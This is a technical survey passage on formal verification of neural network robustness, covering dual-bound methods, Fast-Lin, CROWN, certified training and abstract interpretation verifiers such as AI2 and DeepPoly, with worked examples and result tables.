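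Wang and colleagues later tested whether better bounds alone would fix this. They added the parallel-line relaxation to ReluVal but kept its input splitting. This version settled about 15% more MNIST cases on average but still usually timed out at larger distances. Neurify, which uses the same relaxation but splits ReLUs instead of the input, settled up to 65% more.

All the other solvers also tended to slow down as the number of inputs grew, even with the same number of hidden neurons. Bunel and colleagues found this with small networks trained to tell odd digits from even ones, using between 5 and 784 numbers to describe each image.

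The ranking of methods can also change between benchmarks. MIPplanet solved fewer ACAS Xu queries than Reluplex, while the mixed-integer verifier MIPVerify was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex on small MNIST networks. These comparisons differ in both the mixed-integer program and the queries. Many ACAS Xu properties cover wide input ranges, which leave more ReLUs unstable than small changes to an image do.

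For image networks, Bunel and colleagues returned to splitting ReLUs. Their later method, BaBSR, uses a single backward pass to estimate how much splitting each unstable ReLU would raise the lower bound. It also replaces the linear programs that BaBSB solves for the hidden neurons with bounds that are faster to compute, and solves one linear program for the final output. This was still slow on the 4,804-ReLU MNIST classifier, where each linear program took more than two seconds, limiting a verifier to fewer than 1,800 nodes an hour.

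## Dual linear programs from machine learning

A solver that takes minutes or hours per query can still be useful if the network is already trained and the queries are few. But researchers working on adversarial examples wanted to use proofs during training, which requires a worst-case robustness calculation for each image at every step. The MNIST training set has 60,000 images, so a hundred passes over it require six million of these calculations. At MIPVerify's 3.5 seconds per image, they would take about eight months.

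The usual shortcut was to attack each training image and train the network on the result. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) points out that this minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss, because a stronger attack might do more damage. The network can learn to defeat one attack without becoming robust. Minimising an upper bound is safer because it limits the damage from every attack, including those nobody has tried. *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) derives such a bound from the triangle relaxation without solving a linear program.

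### Bounding a linear program without solving it

Wong and Kolter start from the same triangle relaxation as Planet. For each wrong class, a linear program minimises the right class's score minus that class's score. A ten-class problem therefore needs nine linear programs per image, each with a variable for every neuron.

One can bound a minimum from below without finding it by multiplying each constraint by a non-negative number, called a multiplier, and adding the results. Every permitted point satisfies the sum, so if the multipliers leave only the margin on one side, the other side is a lower bound on the margin. The Planet proof for the two-neuron network used this method, adding the triangles' upper limits on a and b with a multiplier of 1 each to get y ≥ −4. Multipliers of 1/2 on those limits and 1/2 on the plain limits a ≤ 4 and b ≤ 4 would have given y ≥ −6, which is weaker but still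 true.

Finding the best multipliers is itself a linear program, the dual of the original. By weak duality, any multipliers that satisfy the dual's constraints give a valid bound, even if they aren't the best ones. A verifier can therefore guess multipliers that satisfy those constraints instead of solving the dual, though a poor guess gives a looser bound.

### One backward pass

Wong and Kolter found that the dual's constraints have the form of a network run backwards, much like backpropagation, the standard method for computing gradients in training. This backward pass gives each neuron two numbers, ν̂ for its output and ν for its pre-activation. When either number is positive, the margin falls as the corresponding value rises.

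The pass starts with ν = −1 at the margin. To go back through layer i, it multiplies by the transposed weights, so ν̂_{i−1} = W_iᵀν_i. To go back through a ReLU with bounds l and u, it uses one of these rules:

| ReLU | ν | Added to the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Inactive | 0 | 0 |
| Active | ν̂ | 0 |
| Unstable, ν̂ positive or zero | ν̂·u/(u − l) | l·ν |
| Unstable, ν̂ negative | α·ν̂, for any α from 0 to 1 | 0 |

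In the third row, the margin is lowest when the ReLU's output is as high as possible, so the rule uses the upper side of the triangle. That side has slope u/(u − l), and its constant term adds l·ν, which is negative, to the bound. In the last row, the margin is lowest when the output is as low as possible, so any mixture of the triangle's two lower sides, y ≥ αx, is valid.

When the pass reaches the inputs, each coordinate can move by ε in the direction that hurts the margin. For a box centred on x*, the complete bound is

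J = −Σ ν_i·B_i − ν̂_0·x* − ε‖ν̂_0‖₁ + Σ l·max(ν, 0).

The first sum covers the biases and the last covers the unstable ReLUs. The l-1 norm ‖ν̂_0‖₁ sums the absolute values of the numbers that reach the inputs.

In the two-neuron network, x* is (0, 0), ε is 2, and y takes the place of the margin:

- At y, ν is −1. Both weights into y are −1, so ν̂ is 1 for a and for b.
- Both ReLUs are unstable with bounds of −4 and 4, so their slope is 1/2 and ν is 1/2 for each.
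- Each input receives 1/2 from one neuron and −1/2 from the other, so ν̂ is 0 at both inputs.
- Each ReLU adds −4 × 1/2 = −2, which gives J = −4.

This is the true minimum, and the calculation needed no solver.

### The price of a fixed slope

The slopes α are the only free choice in the pass. Wong and Kolter set each of them to u/(u − l), the slope of the triangle's upper side. The pass then multiplies ν̂ by u/(u − l) at every unstable ReLU, whatever the sign of ν̂, so the whole pass becomes a product of fixed matrices. This choice bounds the ReLU between two parallel lines, which Neurify later used too. Fast-Lin (2018) reaches the same bound by substituting those lines backwards through the network.

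The fixed slope can give a looser bound than the linear program. Suppose we want a lower bound on a alone. The triangle includes a ≥ 0, so the linear program returns 0. With α = 1/2, the pass uses a ≥ (x1 + x2)/2 and returns −2, which no ReLU can output. Setting α = 0 would give the exact bound.

Wong and Kolter measured this loss on an MNIST classifier by solving the linear programs exactly. The two bounds were very close for a network trained with their own method, and much further apart for random or ordinarily trained networks.

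The pass also needs l and u for every hidden neuron. Wong and Kolter get them from the same calculation by treating each neuron as the output, one layer at a time. These bounds can therefore settle some phases for which Planet has to solve linear programs.

In a deep network, these bounds are much tighter than those from interval arithmetic. For a random network with two inputs and four hidden layers of 100 neurons, Wong and Kolter give the true range of one output as 1.81 to 1.85. Their relaxation gave bounds close to this range, while layer-by-layer intervals gave −11.68 to 13.47.

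Bounding all the hidden neurons takes the most computation. It requires passing one vector through the network for every input dimension (784 for MNIST) and another for every unstable ReLU.

### From a bound to a training loss

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for a classifier, depends only on the differences between class scores. Wong and Kolter replace those differences with their worst-case bounds. The right class gets a score of 0, and each wrong class gets −J, an upper bound on how far its score can exceed the right class's. If J is 2 for one wrong class and −0.5 for another, the loss is log(1 + e⁻² + e^0.5), or about 1.02. The true loss cannot exceed this value anywhere in the box.

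Every step of the calculation, including the neuron bounds, is differentiable, so ordinary gradient methods can train the network on this loss. Training lowers the loss partly by changing the scores and partly by tightening the bound. The term ε‖ν̂_0‖₁ penalises large weights, and each unstable ReLU with positive ν lowers J, so training discourages both. Wong and Kolter's trained MNIST filters were mostly zeros, some entirely, and few ReLUs remained unstable. This helps explain why such networks were later so easy to verify with MIPVerify.

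Training sometimes got stuck when it began at the full ε of 0.1. Starting at 0.05 and raising ε gradually over the first half of the run fixed this for every random start that was observed to fail.

### Guarantees on MNIST and other small problems

The MNIST network has two convolutional layers with 16 and 32 filters and a fully connected layer of 100 units. The table gives results from the paper's 2018 conference version. The attack is projected gradient descent, and the last column is the proven upper bound on the error under any attack within ε.

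| Data | ε | Training | Error on unaltered inputs | Error under attack | Proven limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | Ordinary | 1.07% | 81.68% | 100% |
| | | Robust | 1.80% | 4.11% | 5.82% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.1 | Ordinary | 9.36% | 81.85% | 100% |
| | | Robust | 21.73% | 31.63% | 34.53% |
| Human activity (phone sensors) | 0.05 | Ordinary | 4.95% | 63.82% | 81.56% |
| | | Robust | 7.80% | 21.52% | 21.90% |
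| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.01 | Ordinary | 16.01% | 83.43% | 100% |
| | | Robust | 20.38% | 33.74% | 40.67% |

After robust training, the error rate under attack and the proven upper bound on error differed by at most seven percentage points. The bound for MNIST was somewhat pessimistic, since MIPVerify later computed the classifier's true worst-case error as 4.38%. Robust training reduced ordinary accuracy only slightly on MNIST, but on Fashion-MNIST it more than doubled the error on unaltered images.

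Training took about five hours on one Titan X graphics card and required between 100 and 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training. That was acceptable for MNIST, but the number of vectors grows with the size of both the input and the network, so the method would not scale to much larger problems without changes.

### CIFAR-10 and larger networks

*Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (Wong, Metzen and colleagues, 2018) made those changes. It derived a separate backward rule for each kind of layer, so a program can assemble the dual of a network from its parts. This allowed the method to handle residual networks, in which some values skip past layers and rejoin the calculation later. In the backward pass, the skip connections run in the opposite direction.

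They also replaced the exact norm ‖ν̂_0‖₁ during training with an estimate based on random vectors whose entries follow the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails. When such a vector is multiplied with ν̂_0, the absolute value of the result is equally likely to fall above or below ‖ν̂_0‖₁, so the median over a few random vectors approximates the norm. A similar method handles the unstable ReLUs. Fifty random vectors could thus replace the thousands of vectors needed for the exact calculation, and the amount of computation grew in proportion to the network's size instead of its square.

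An estimate can be too low, so it proves nothing by itself. The exact bound can be used for testing, however, which needs less memory than training. On the small MNIST network, exact training gave a proven limit of 4.48%, compared with 4.99% for training with estimates.

The CIFAR-10 results below are for single networks. The "small" network uses the MNIST design from the earlier paper, the "large" network has four convolutional layers and two fully connected layers, and the residual network has four blocks.

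| Network | Hidden units | Seconds per epoch | Unaltered error, ε = 2/255 | Proven limit, ε = 2/255 | Unaltered error, ε = 8/255 | Proven limit, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 6,244 | 48 | 38.91% | 52.75% | 72.24% | 79.25% |
| Large | 62,464 | 466 | 31.28% | 46.59% | 80.56% | 83.43% |
| Residual | 107,496 | 1,685 | 31.72% | 46.11% | 71.33% | 78.22% |

Sixty epochs, or passes over the training set, took less than an hour for the small network and about 28 hours for the residual one, whose limit at 2/255 was only slightly better than the large network's. At 8/255, the best of the three misclassified 71% of unaltered images. The best network trained on attacks had an error of 53% under the attacks known at the time, but it had no proven limit.

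The paper's abstract gives a lower figure for 2/255, 36.4%, which comes from a cascade of residual networks. Each network trains on the images that the earlier ones could not certify. To classify an image, the cascade uses the first network that can certify its prediction. The error on unaltered images rises to 35.93%, almost the same as the 36.4% limit.

The cascade's guarantee has a gap. Suppose the first network labels an image "cat" but cannot certify it, and the second certifies "dog". A small change to the image might move it deeper into the first network's "cat" region, where that network can certify its label, and the cascade would then answer "cat". Each certificate covers one network's prediction, but an attacker can change which network answers. The single-network figures do not have this problem.

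### A dual for other activation functions

*A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* (Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues, 2018) presents a method for verifying existing networks, including those with smooth activation functions. The method keeps each activation function exact and relaxes the equations that connect the neurons, a technique called Lagrangian relaxation.

The two-neuron network shows how it works. Let p = x1 + x2 and q = −x1 − x2 be the pre-activations. Since p + q is always 0, subtracting any multiple m of it changes nothing:

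a + b = (a − m·p) + (b − m·q).

Now let p and q vary independently between −4 and 4. Each bracket involves a single neuron, and for m between 0 and 1 its maximum is the larger of 4 − 4m and 4m. The resulting lower bound on y is −8 at m = 0, which is the interval bound, −6 at m = 1/4, and −4 at m = 1/2.

A larger network has multipliers for every neuron, and a gradient-like method improves them step by step. Any setting of the multipliers gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop at any time. The one-neuron problems have simple solutions for ReLU, sigmoid and tanh units, and MaxPool nodes need only a little more work. The input region can also have other shapes, such as the set of all images that differ from the original in at most k pixels.

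For ReLU networks, Dvijotham and colleagues prove that the best multipliers give exactly the bound of Planet's linear program. Wong and Kolter's fixed slopes can give a looser bound, and improving them is a harder, non-convex problem because the slopes of successive layers multiply each other. The new dual is convex, so a suitable iterative method approaches the best bound, but it takes many steps instead of one pass. The experiments allowed 300 seconds for each combination of image and wrong class, or up to 45 minutes per image.

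On MNIST networks with smooth activations, the bounds nearly matched the best attacks for changes of up to two pixel levels out of 255. Dvijotham and colleagues also report the first non-trivial guarantees for CIFAR-10, on networks trained against attacks, though they call the models' quality "rather poor". Wong and colleagues cite this result as the previous best, with an upper bound of 80% on error at ε = 2/255, and report 36.4% for their own method. Most of that improvement probably comes from training the network to improve the bound, which Dvijotham and colleagues had not done. *Training verified learners with learned verifiers* (2018) later built their dual into a training method.

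### A semidefinite certificate for one hidden layer

Raghunathan and colleagues released a first version of their paper shortly before Wong and Kolter's appeared. They bound the margin's gradient, since the margin can fall within the box by at most ε times the largest l-1 norm of that gradient. In a network with one hidden layer, the gradient is the sum of one fixed vector for each active ReLU. The certificate allows every ReLU any slope from 0 to 1, even if no input produces that combination of slopes.

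Finding the largest gradient then means maximizing an expression built from products of pairs of variables, which is similar to a known NP-hard problem on graphs. Raghunathan and colleagues relax it to a semidefinite program, which replaces the products with the entries of a matrix that is required to have no negative eigenvalues. The answer does not depend on the image, so they solve one program for each of the 45 pairs of digits. Solving these programs took about eight hours per network, but certifying an image afterward takes little more computation than running the network on it.

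The certificate also proves y ≥ −4 for the two-neuron network. But because it doesn't depend on the image, it can't exploit ReLUs that are stable near it. For the variant y = −a − 2b with inputs within 0.5 of (1, 1), b is always 0 and the true minimum is −3. The triangle relaxation finds this minimum, but the semidefinite certificate gives a bound of −4 because it allows for the steeper slope on the other side of the square.

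Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in the survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, classify all three methods as dual optimisation, but the methods make different trade-offs:

| | Wong and Kolter | Dvijotham and colleagues | Raghunathan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | Any | Any | One hidden layer |
| Activations | ReLU | ReLU, sigmoid, tanh, MaxPool and others | Any with slopes between 0 and 1 |
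| Tightness | At most that of the triangle relaxation | Equal to the triangle relaxation for ReLUs, at the best multipliers | Sometimes tighter than the triangle relaxation, sometimes looser |
| Work | Backward passes for each image | Many steps for each image and wrong class | Hours for each network, then very little for each image |

Raghunathan and colleagues trained a network with 500 hidden units to minimise their certificate, using the dual of the semidefinite program to avoid solving it at every step. It misclassified 4.2% of unaltered MNIST images, and the certificate limited the error at ε = 0.1 to 35%. Wong and Kolter trained a network of the same size with their own bound, which allowed a direct comparison:

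| Network trained with | Error under attack | Semidefinite limit | Linear-programming limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semidefinite bound | 15% | 35% | 99% |
| Linear-programming bound | 22% | 93% | 26% |

Each method gives a useful guarantee for its own network and almost none for the other. The attack succeeded on only 15% of images for the first network, so the limit of 99% mostly reflects a loose bound rather than a weak network. In 2017 and early 2018, a bound that took little compute was therefore much more useful for training a new network than for verifying somebody else's. Later in 2018, the same group's *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* presented a tighter semidefinite relaxation for deep ReLU networks, which gave meaningful guarantees for three networks trained without it.

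## Linear bounds by backward substitution: Fast-Lin and CROWN

Wong and Kolter's backward pass needs no solver, but they derived it from the dual of a linear program. In *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) derived the same bound by substituting one inequality into another. Their purpose was also different: to measure the robustness of existing networks, including those not trained to be verifiable. For each image, their algorithm, Fast-Lin, looks for the largest ε it can certify, which is a lower bound on the minimum adversarial distortion.

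### From the output back to the inputs

Suppose Fast-Lin already has bounds l and u on the pre-activation x of every hidden neuron. It places the output y of an unstable ReLU between the same parallel lines as Neurify:

u·x / (u − l) ≤ y ≤ u(x − l) / (u − l).

To find a lower bound on the network's output, Fast-Lin starts with the last layer, which is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs. It replaces each neuron's output with its lower line if the weight is positive and its upper line if the weight is negative, because subtracting a larger number gives a smaller result. The expression now contains the pre-activations of the last hidden layer, which are weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs. In a process called backward substitution, Fast-Lin multiplies these out, collects the terms and repeats the step until only the inputs remain.

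In the two-neuron network, y = −a − b and both weights are negative, so Fast-Lin uses the upper lines:

y ≥ −(x1 + x2 + 4)/2 − (−x1 − x2 + 4)/2 = −4.

The inputs cancel, as they did in Planet's relaxation, so this proves that y is always greater than −5. For an upper bound on y, Fast-Lin uses the lower lines and gets 0, which is also exact.

### The formula and its cost

For a network whose output layer is layer m, let D_k be a diagonal matrix with one slope for each ReLU in hidden layer k: 1 if it is active, 0 if it is inactive and u/(u − l) if it is unstable. The row A_k contains the coefficients on the pre-activations of layer k. For a single output, A_m = 1 and

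A_k = A_{k+1} W_{k+1} D_k, ending with A_0 = A_1 W_1.

Every input x in the region then satisfies

f(x) ≥ A_0·x + Σ A_k·B_k − Σ A_{k,r}·l_{k,r},

where the last sum covers only the unstable ReLUs with a negative coefficient.

The remaining expression is linear in the inputs, so its minimum over a ball of radius ε around x* has a closed form, A_0·x* − ε‖A_0‖_q plus the constant terms. The norm ‖·‖_q depends on how the query measures distance. If the ball is a box, ‖A_0‖_q is the l-1 norm of A_0, as in Wong and Kolter's formula. If the query measures distance by the l-1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes to all inputs, then ‖A_0‖_q is the largest absolute coefficient in A_0, because the worst attack puts the entire change into the input with that coefficient.

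This is Wong and Kolter's bound with different symbols. Their ν_k equals −A_k, and substituting this into their formula for J gives the expression above, term by term. Their fixed slope u/(u − l) is the slope of Fast-Lin's lower line. Weng and colleagues note the match and call it a coincidence. They chose parallel lines to save computation, because the same matrices then give both the upper and lower bounds.

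Like Wong and Kolter's method, Fast-Lin computes l and u for the hidden neurons by treating each layer in turn as the output. Bounding all the neurons in layer k takes about k − 1 products of weight matrices, so a network with m layers takes about m(m − 1)/2. With n neurons per layer, each product takes on the order of n³ operations, for a total proportional to m²n³. This total is large for a deep, wide network, but it is predictable because it does not depend on how many phase patterns are possible.

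Finally, Fast-Lin runs a binary search of up to 15 steps for the largest ε that it can certify. There is no direct formula for this ε because changing ε changes l and u for every hidden neuron, so Fast-Lin recomputes all the bounds at each step.

### Distance from the exact answer

Weng and colleagues tested Fast-Lin on 100 random test images per network. For each image, they looked for the smallest distortion that produces a particular wrong class: the runner-up, a random class or the least likely one. They also solved the triangle relaxation exactly, with linear programs for every neuron. Reluplex could find the exact smallest distortion only for toy MNIST networks with 20 neurons per layer. The table gives average distortions in the l-infinity norm and the time per image on one processor core.

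| Layers | Wrong class | Fast-Lin | Linear programs | Reluplex (exact) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Runner-up | 0.0191 (3.1 ms) | 0.0197 (1.7 s) | 0.0415 (134 s) |
| 2 | Random | 0.0309 (3.3 ms) | 0.0319 (1.9 s) | 0.0777 (38 s) |
| 2 | Least likely | 0.0448 (3.4 ms) | 0.0462 (2.0 s) | 0.1171 (360 s) |
| 3 | Runner-up | 0.0158 (5.6 ms) | 0.0171 (6.1 s) | 0.0423 (4.7 hours) |
| 3 | Random | 0.0229 (6.1 ms) | 0.0246 (7.2 s) | 0.0682 (11.6 hours) |
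| 3 | Least likely | 0.0304 (6.6 ms) | 0.0326 (7.3 s) | 0.1045 (12.6 hours) |

The paper reports a speed-up of more than 10,000 times over Reluplex, which is accurate for the easiest case in its results table. On the three-layer networks, the factor is between 3 and 7 million. Fast-Lin is less precise, however, certifying between 29% and 46% of the true distance to the nearest adversarial example.

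Most of that loss comes from the triangle relaxation. Solving the relaxation exactly took hundreds of times as long as Fast-Lin and raised the bounds by only 3% to 8%, which left them far below the exact values. For the l-2 norm, the ordinary straight-line distance, Fast-Lin's parallel lines loosened the bounds more, leaving them 31% to 34% below those obtained by solving the relaxation exactly.

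On MNIST networks with two or three layers of 1,024 neurons, solving a linear program for every neuron was too slow. Weng and colleagues therefore solved one only for the output and took the hidden bounds from Fast-Lin. In the l-infinity norm, this gave bounds about 10% better than Fast-Lin's but took 42 to 172 times as long. The abstract's range of 33 to 14,000 times also includes the toy networks and the other norms.

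The linear programs were impractical for networks with more than 4,000 neurons. Fast-Lin's largest test used a CIFAR-10 network with six layers of 2,048 neurons and took about 37 seconds per image in the l-infinity norm and about a minute in the other norms.

Training against attacks greatly increased the distance Fast-Lin could certify. On the four-layer MNIST network, the average certified distance for a random wrong class rose from 0.008 to 0.112, while accuracy fell only from 98.6% to 98.1%. The training used attacks with ε = 0.3, so the certified distance was a little over a third of the attack distance. Still, the increase confirmed that the network had become more robust, not just better at resisting one attack.

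The same paper introduced Fast-Lip, which bounds how quickly the margin can change. It takes the neuron bounds from Fast-Lin, lets each unstable ReLU have a slope of 0 or 1, and computes the largest possible gradient with respect to each input. In the two-neuron network, the gradient of y with respect to each input lies between −1 and 1. Each input can move by 2 from the centre, where y is 0, so y cannot fall below −4. Liu and colleagues note that this gradient bound is equivalent to the quantity behind Raghunathan and colleagues' certificate, extended to several layers.

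Fast-Lip gave a better l-1 bound than Fast-Lin on two-layer networks, 5.10 compared with 3.88 in one test. It did much worse on deep networks. On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, it certified an l-infinity distance of 0.00008, while Fast-Lin certified 0.00134. Many neurons in the last layers of a deep network are unstable, and Fast-Lip's bound is based on the worst combination of their phases.

### A limit on fast approximations

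Weng and colleagues also prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a certified distance within a factor of 0.99 ln n of the true minimum l-1 distortion for every ReLU network with n neurons.

The proof uses the set-cover problem, which is to find the smallest number of given sets that together contain every element. For the sets {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {3}, the answer is two. Earlier research had shown that this number is hard to approximate within a factor of about ln n, where n is the number of elements.

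Weng and colleagues build a network with one input for each set in a set-cover problem and start from an image in which all inputs are 0. Raising an input to 1 selects its set and adds 1 to the l-1 distance from that image. The output becomes positive only if the selected sets cover every element, so the distance to the nearest adversarial example gives the size of the smallest cover.

Inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, which caused the error in Katz and colleagues' printed hardness proof. In this proof, with d sets, an input counts as selected only if it exceeds 1 − 1/d. Setting an input to 1/2 therefore has no benefit, and the distance still matches the size of the cover almost exactly. The network also needs neurons for the sets and for combining the results, so the constant in front of ln n may be smaller than the theorem's 0.99 if n counts every neuron.

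The theorem rules out a fast verifier that is always nearly exact, no matter how its designers choose the lines. It provides little information about how a verifier performs on a trained image classifier, because the hard cases are networks built to encode set-cover problems. The construction also doesn't carry over directly to the l-infinity norm, where selecting all the sets takes no larger a perturbation than selecting one.

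### CROWN: a lower line for each neuron

Backward substitution remains valid even if the upper and lower lines have different slopes. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) uses this to generalise Fast-Lin to CROWN. For an unstable ReLU, CROWN keeps Fast-Lin's upper line and replaces the lower one with y ≥ αx, where α can be any number from 0 to 1.

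Take a ReLU with l = −1 and u = 3. The upper line is 0.75x + 0.75.

| Region | Lower limit | Upper limit | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval box | 0 | 3 | 12 |
| Parallel lines (Fast-Lin) | 0.75x | 0.75x + 0.75 | 3 |
| Lower line of slope 1 (CROWN) | x | 0.75x + 0.75 | 2 |
| Triangle | max(0, x) | 0.75x + 0.75 | 1.5 |

For this neuron, the area between the two lines is 6 − 4α. The area is always linear in α, so it is smallest at either α = 0 or α = 1. CROWN sets α to 1 if u is at least −l, and to 0 otherwise. DeepPoly, a verifier from research on program analysis, also minimises this area.

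The triangle is still smaller because it uses both y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x. Backward substitution replaces each neuron with a single line, so it can use only one of these bounds or a mixture of the two.

A smaller area does not guarantee a better bound. For a lower bound on this ReLU's output alone, Fast-Lin's line gives −0.75, while CROWN's gives −1. CROWN's line, y = x, is exact for positive inputs but furthest from the ReLU at x = −1, where this minimum occurs. A slope of 0 gives the exact bound, 0. In the two-neuron network, every slope encloses the same area, 16, so the rule does not determine which slope to use. CROWN's rule is therefore a heuristic, and later verifiers improved on it by optimising the slopes with gradient descent.

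Zhang and colleagues compared CROWN with Fast-Lin on the same trained networks, images and wrong classes that Weng and colleagues used. The table gives average l-infinity distances for a random wrong class. The attack column shows the average distance at which an attack succeeded, so the true minimum lies between CROWN's bound and that number.

| Network (layers × neurons) | Fast-Lin | CROWN | Gain | Attack | Time, Fast-Lin | Time, CROWN |
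|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 × 1,024 | 0.0308 | 0.0335 | 9% | 0.129 | 0.18 s | 0.17 s |
| MNIST, 3 × 1,024 | 0.0222 | 0.0258 | 16% | 0.148 | 0.78 s | 1.4 s |
| MNIST, 4 × 1,024 | 0.0082 | 0.0100 | 21% | 0.130 | 1.5 s | 3.6 s |
| CIFAR-10, 5 × 2,048 | 0.0017 | 0.0021 | 25% | 0.024 | 20 s | 37 s |
| CIFAR-10, 6 × 2,048 | 0.0009 | 0.0011 | 27% | 0.019 | 28 s | 49 s |
| CIFAR-10, 7 × 1,024 | 0.0013 | 0.0017 | 26% | 0.022 | 9 s | 17 s |

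Across all norms and wrong classes, the gain ranged from 8% to 28%. It was larger for deeper networks, probably because tighter bounds in one layer narrow the regions in the next. CROWN usually took about twice as long because its upper and lower bounds no longer share matrices.

The improvement is small compared with the remaining gap. The attack distance was about four times CROWN's bound on the smallest network and 11 to 16 times the bound on the CIFAR-10 networks. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, one step on the usual 256-level scale is about 0.004, so all three CIFAR-10 bounds are smaller than a single step. CROWN and Fast-Lin could process these networks quickly, but an ordinary image file cannot store a change that small, so the bounds, though valid, prove nothing useful about the networks' robustness.

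### Sigmoid, tanh and other curves

CROWN can handle any activation function that it can enclose between two lines. The sigmoid, tanh and arctan functions are S-shaped, curving upwards for negative inputs and downwards for positive ones.

If all possible inputs are positive, the straight line between the curve's two end points lies below the curve, and any tangent lies above it. If they are all negative, the reverse holds. If the range includes zero, CROWN draws the upper line from the left end point, tangent to the curve on the positive side, and the lower line from the right end point, tangent to the curve on the negative side. It finds each point of contact by binary search. If that point would fall outside the range, CROWN uses the line between the two end points for that bound instead.

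For tanh on inputs between −1 and 1, the upper and lower bounding lines both have a slope of about 0.82 and are 0.11 apart. An interval would allow any output from −0.76 to 0.76 at every input.

Planet and Reluplex relied on the ReLU having two linear pieces, so neither could directly handle curved activations such as tanh, though the dual method of Dvijotham and colleagues could. On a six-layer CIFAR-10 network with tanh units, CROWN took one to one and a half minutes per image, about 20% longer than with ReLUs.

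Zhang and colleagues also tried quadratic bounds, with a straight line above the ReLU and a parabola below it. These gave some of the best bounds on small two-layer networks, but the last step requires iterative minimisation instead of a closed formula.

### Convolutions and general graphs

Fast-Lin and CROWN treat a convolutional layer as a fully connected layer with a large weight matrix. A 3 × 3 filter has nine weights, but applying it across a 28 × 28 image corresponds to a 784 × 784 matrix. Nearly all of the matrix's 614,656 entries are zero, and multiplying by them wastes time.

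*CNN-Cert* (Boopathy, Weng and colleagues, 2018) avoids this by keeping the bounds as convolutions during the backward substitution. It reports speed-ups of up to 17 times over Fast-Lin, 11 times over CROWN and 366 times over methods based on dual linear programs, with similar or better bounds. The advantage should shrink in deep networks, where each neuron depends on a larger part of the image.

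CNN-Cert also covers other common parts of image classifiers. In a residual block, it adds the skip connection's coefficients to those from the main path. Batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's values, is linear once training has ended.

MaxPool needs new bounds. For a maximum of two inputs between 0 and 1, CNN-Cert (Boopathy et al.) uses the upper bound 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 0.5, while Planet uses x1 + x2. When both inputs are 1, CNN-Cert's bound is 1.5 and Planet's is 2. When both are 0, Planet's bound is exact and CNN-Cert's is 0.5.

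CNN-Cert still needed a separate derivation for each kind of block. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and Zhang, 2020) automated the derivation with the auto_LiRPA software library. The library applies CROWN-style bounds to a computational graph, which represents a program as connected basic operations. Once each operation has a rule for its linear bounds, the library can combine the rules for any network built from those operations, much as machine-learning software computes gradients automatically.

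Researchers can also use these bounds in training, as Wong and Kolter had done with theirs. Xu and colleagues trained certified versions of complicated architectures, including DenseNet, ResNeXt and the Transformer. Their loss fusion technique bounds the training loss directly rather than a separate margin for every wrong class. This made training practical on Tiny ImageNet and Downscaled ImageNet, which have too many classes for the earlier methods. The same library can bound how changing a network's weights affects its output, and they used this to train a network whose loss provably changes little when its weights change slightly.

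## Abstract interpretation: AI2, DeepZ and DeepPoly

Researchers in program analysis have used abstract interpretation since the 1970s to prove facts about every possible run of a program, for example that it never divides by zero. Like auto_LiRPA, the technique builds proofs from one rule per operation. A feed-forward network is a simple program without loops, and a group at ETH Zurich applied the technique to networks in the verifiers AI2 (2018), DeepZ (2018) and DeepPoly (2019). DeepPoly's ReLU bounds are almost identical to CROWN's, although the two methods came from different fields.

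### Shapes and rules

An abstract interpreter works with a family of shapes called an abstract domain. Each network operation has a rule, called an abstract transformer, that takes a shape and returns one containing every result the operation can produce from points in the first. The analysis starts with a shape that covers the input region and applies the rules in order. If the final shape contains only permitted outputs, the property holds.

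A rule is sound if the shape it returns contains every possible result. If every rule is sound, so is the whole analysis, because each layer's shape contains all the true values and the next rule keeps them all. Researchers can therefore prove soundness one rule at a time and support a new kind of layer by adding one rule. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025) automates such proofs and uses DeepPoly as an example.

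The choice of domain determines the precision and speed of the analysis. *AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) compares three domains on the points (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2). The example replaces x1 with 2x1 − x2, and the property to verify is that the new x1 is at least −2.

| Domain | Whole-number points in the starting shape | Range of 2x1 − x2 | Proves the property? |
|---|---|---|---|
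| Boxes | 9 | −3 to 3 | No |
| Zonotopes | 7 | −2 to 2 | Yes |
| Polyhedra | 5 | −1 to 2 | Yes |
| True values | 4 | −1 to 2 | – |

The box domain is interval arithmetic. The polyhedra domain allows any set of linear inequalities, which makes it precise but very slow. It took several days even on the smallest networks tested in AI2.

Zonotopes are a compromise between precision and speed. A zonotope describes each quantity as a central value plus multiples of noise terms, each ranging from −1 to 1. Different quantities can share noise terms, so the zonotope can record how they depend on each other. In the two-neuron network, the inputs are x1 = 2η1 and x2 = 2η2, and the pre-activations are 2η1 + 2η2 and −2η1 − 2η2. Their sum is therefore exactly 0, which interval arithmetic cannot show. Zonotopes represent weighted sums exactly, so the analysis loses precision only at the activation functions.

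### How AI2 handles a ReLU

AI2, short for "Abstract Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence", uses general operations from program analysis. At an unstable ReLU, it splits the shape into a part where the pre-activation is nonnegative and a part where it is negative. It leaves the first part unchanged, sets the neuron's value to 0 in the second, and joins the results into one shape. It then moves to the next neuron in the layer.

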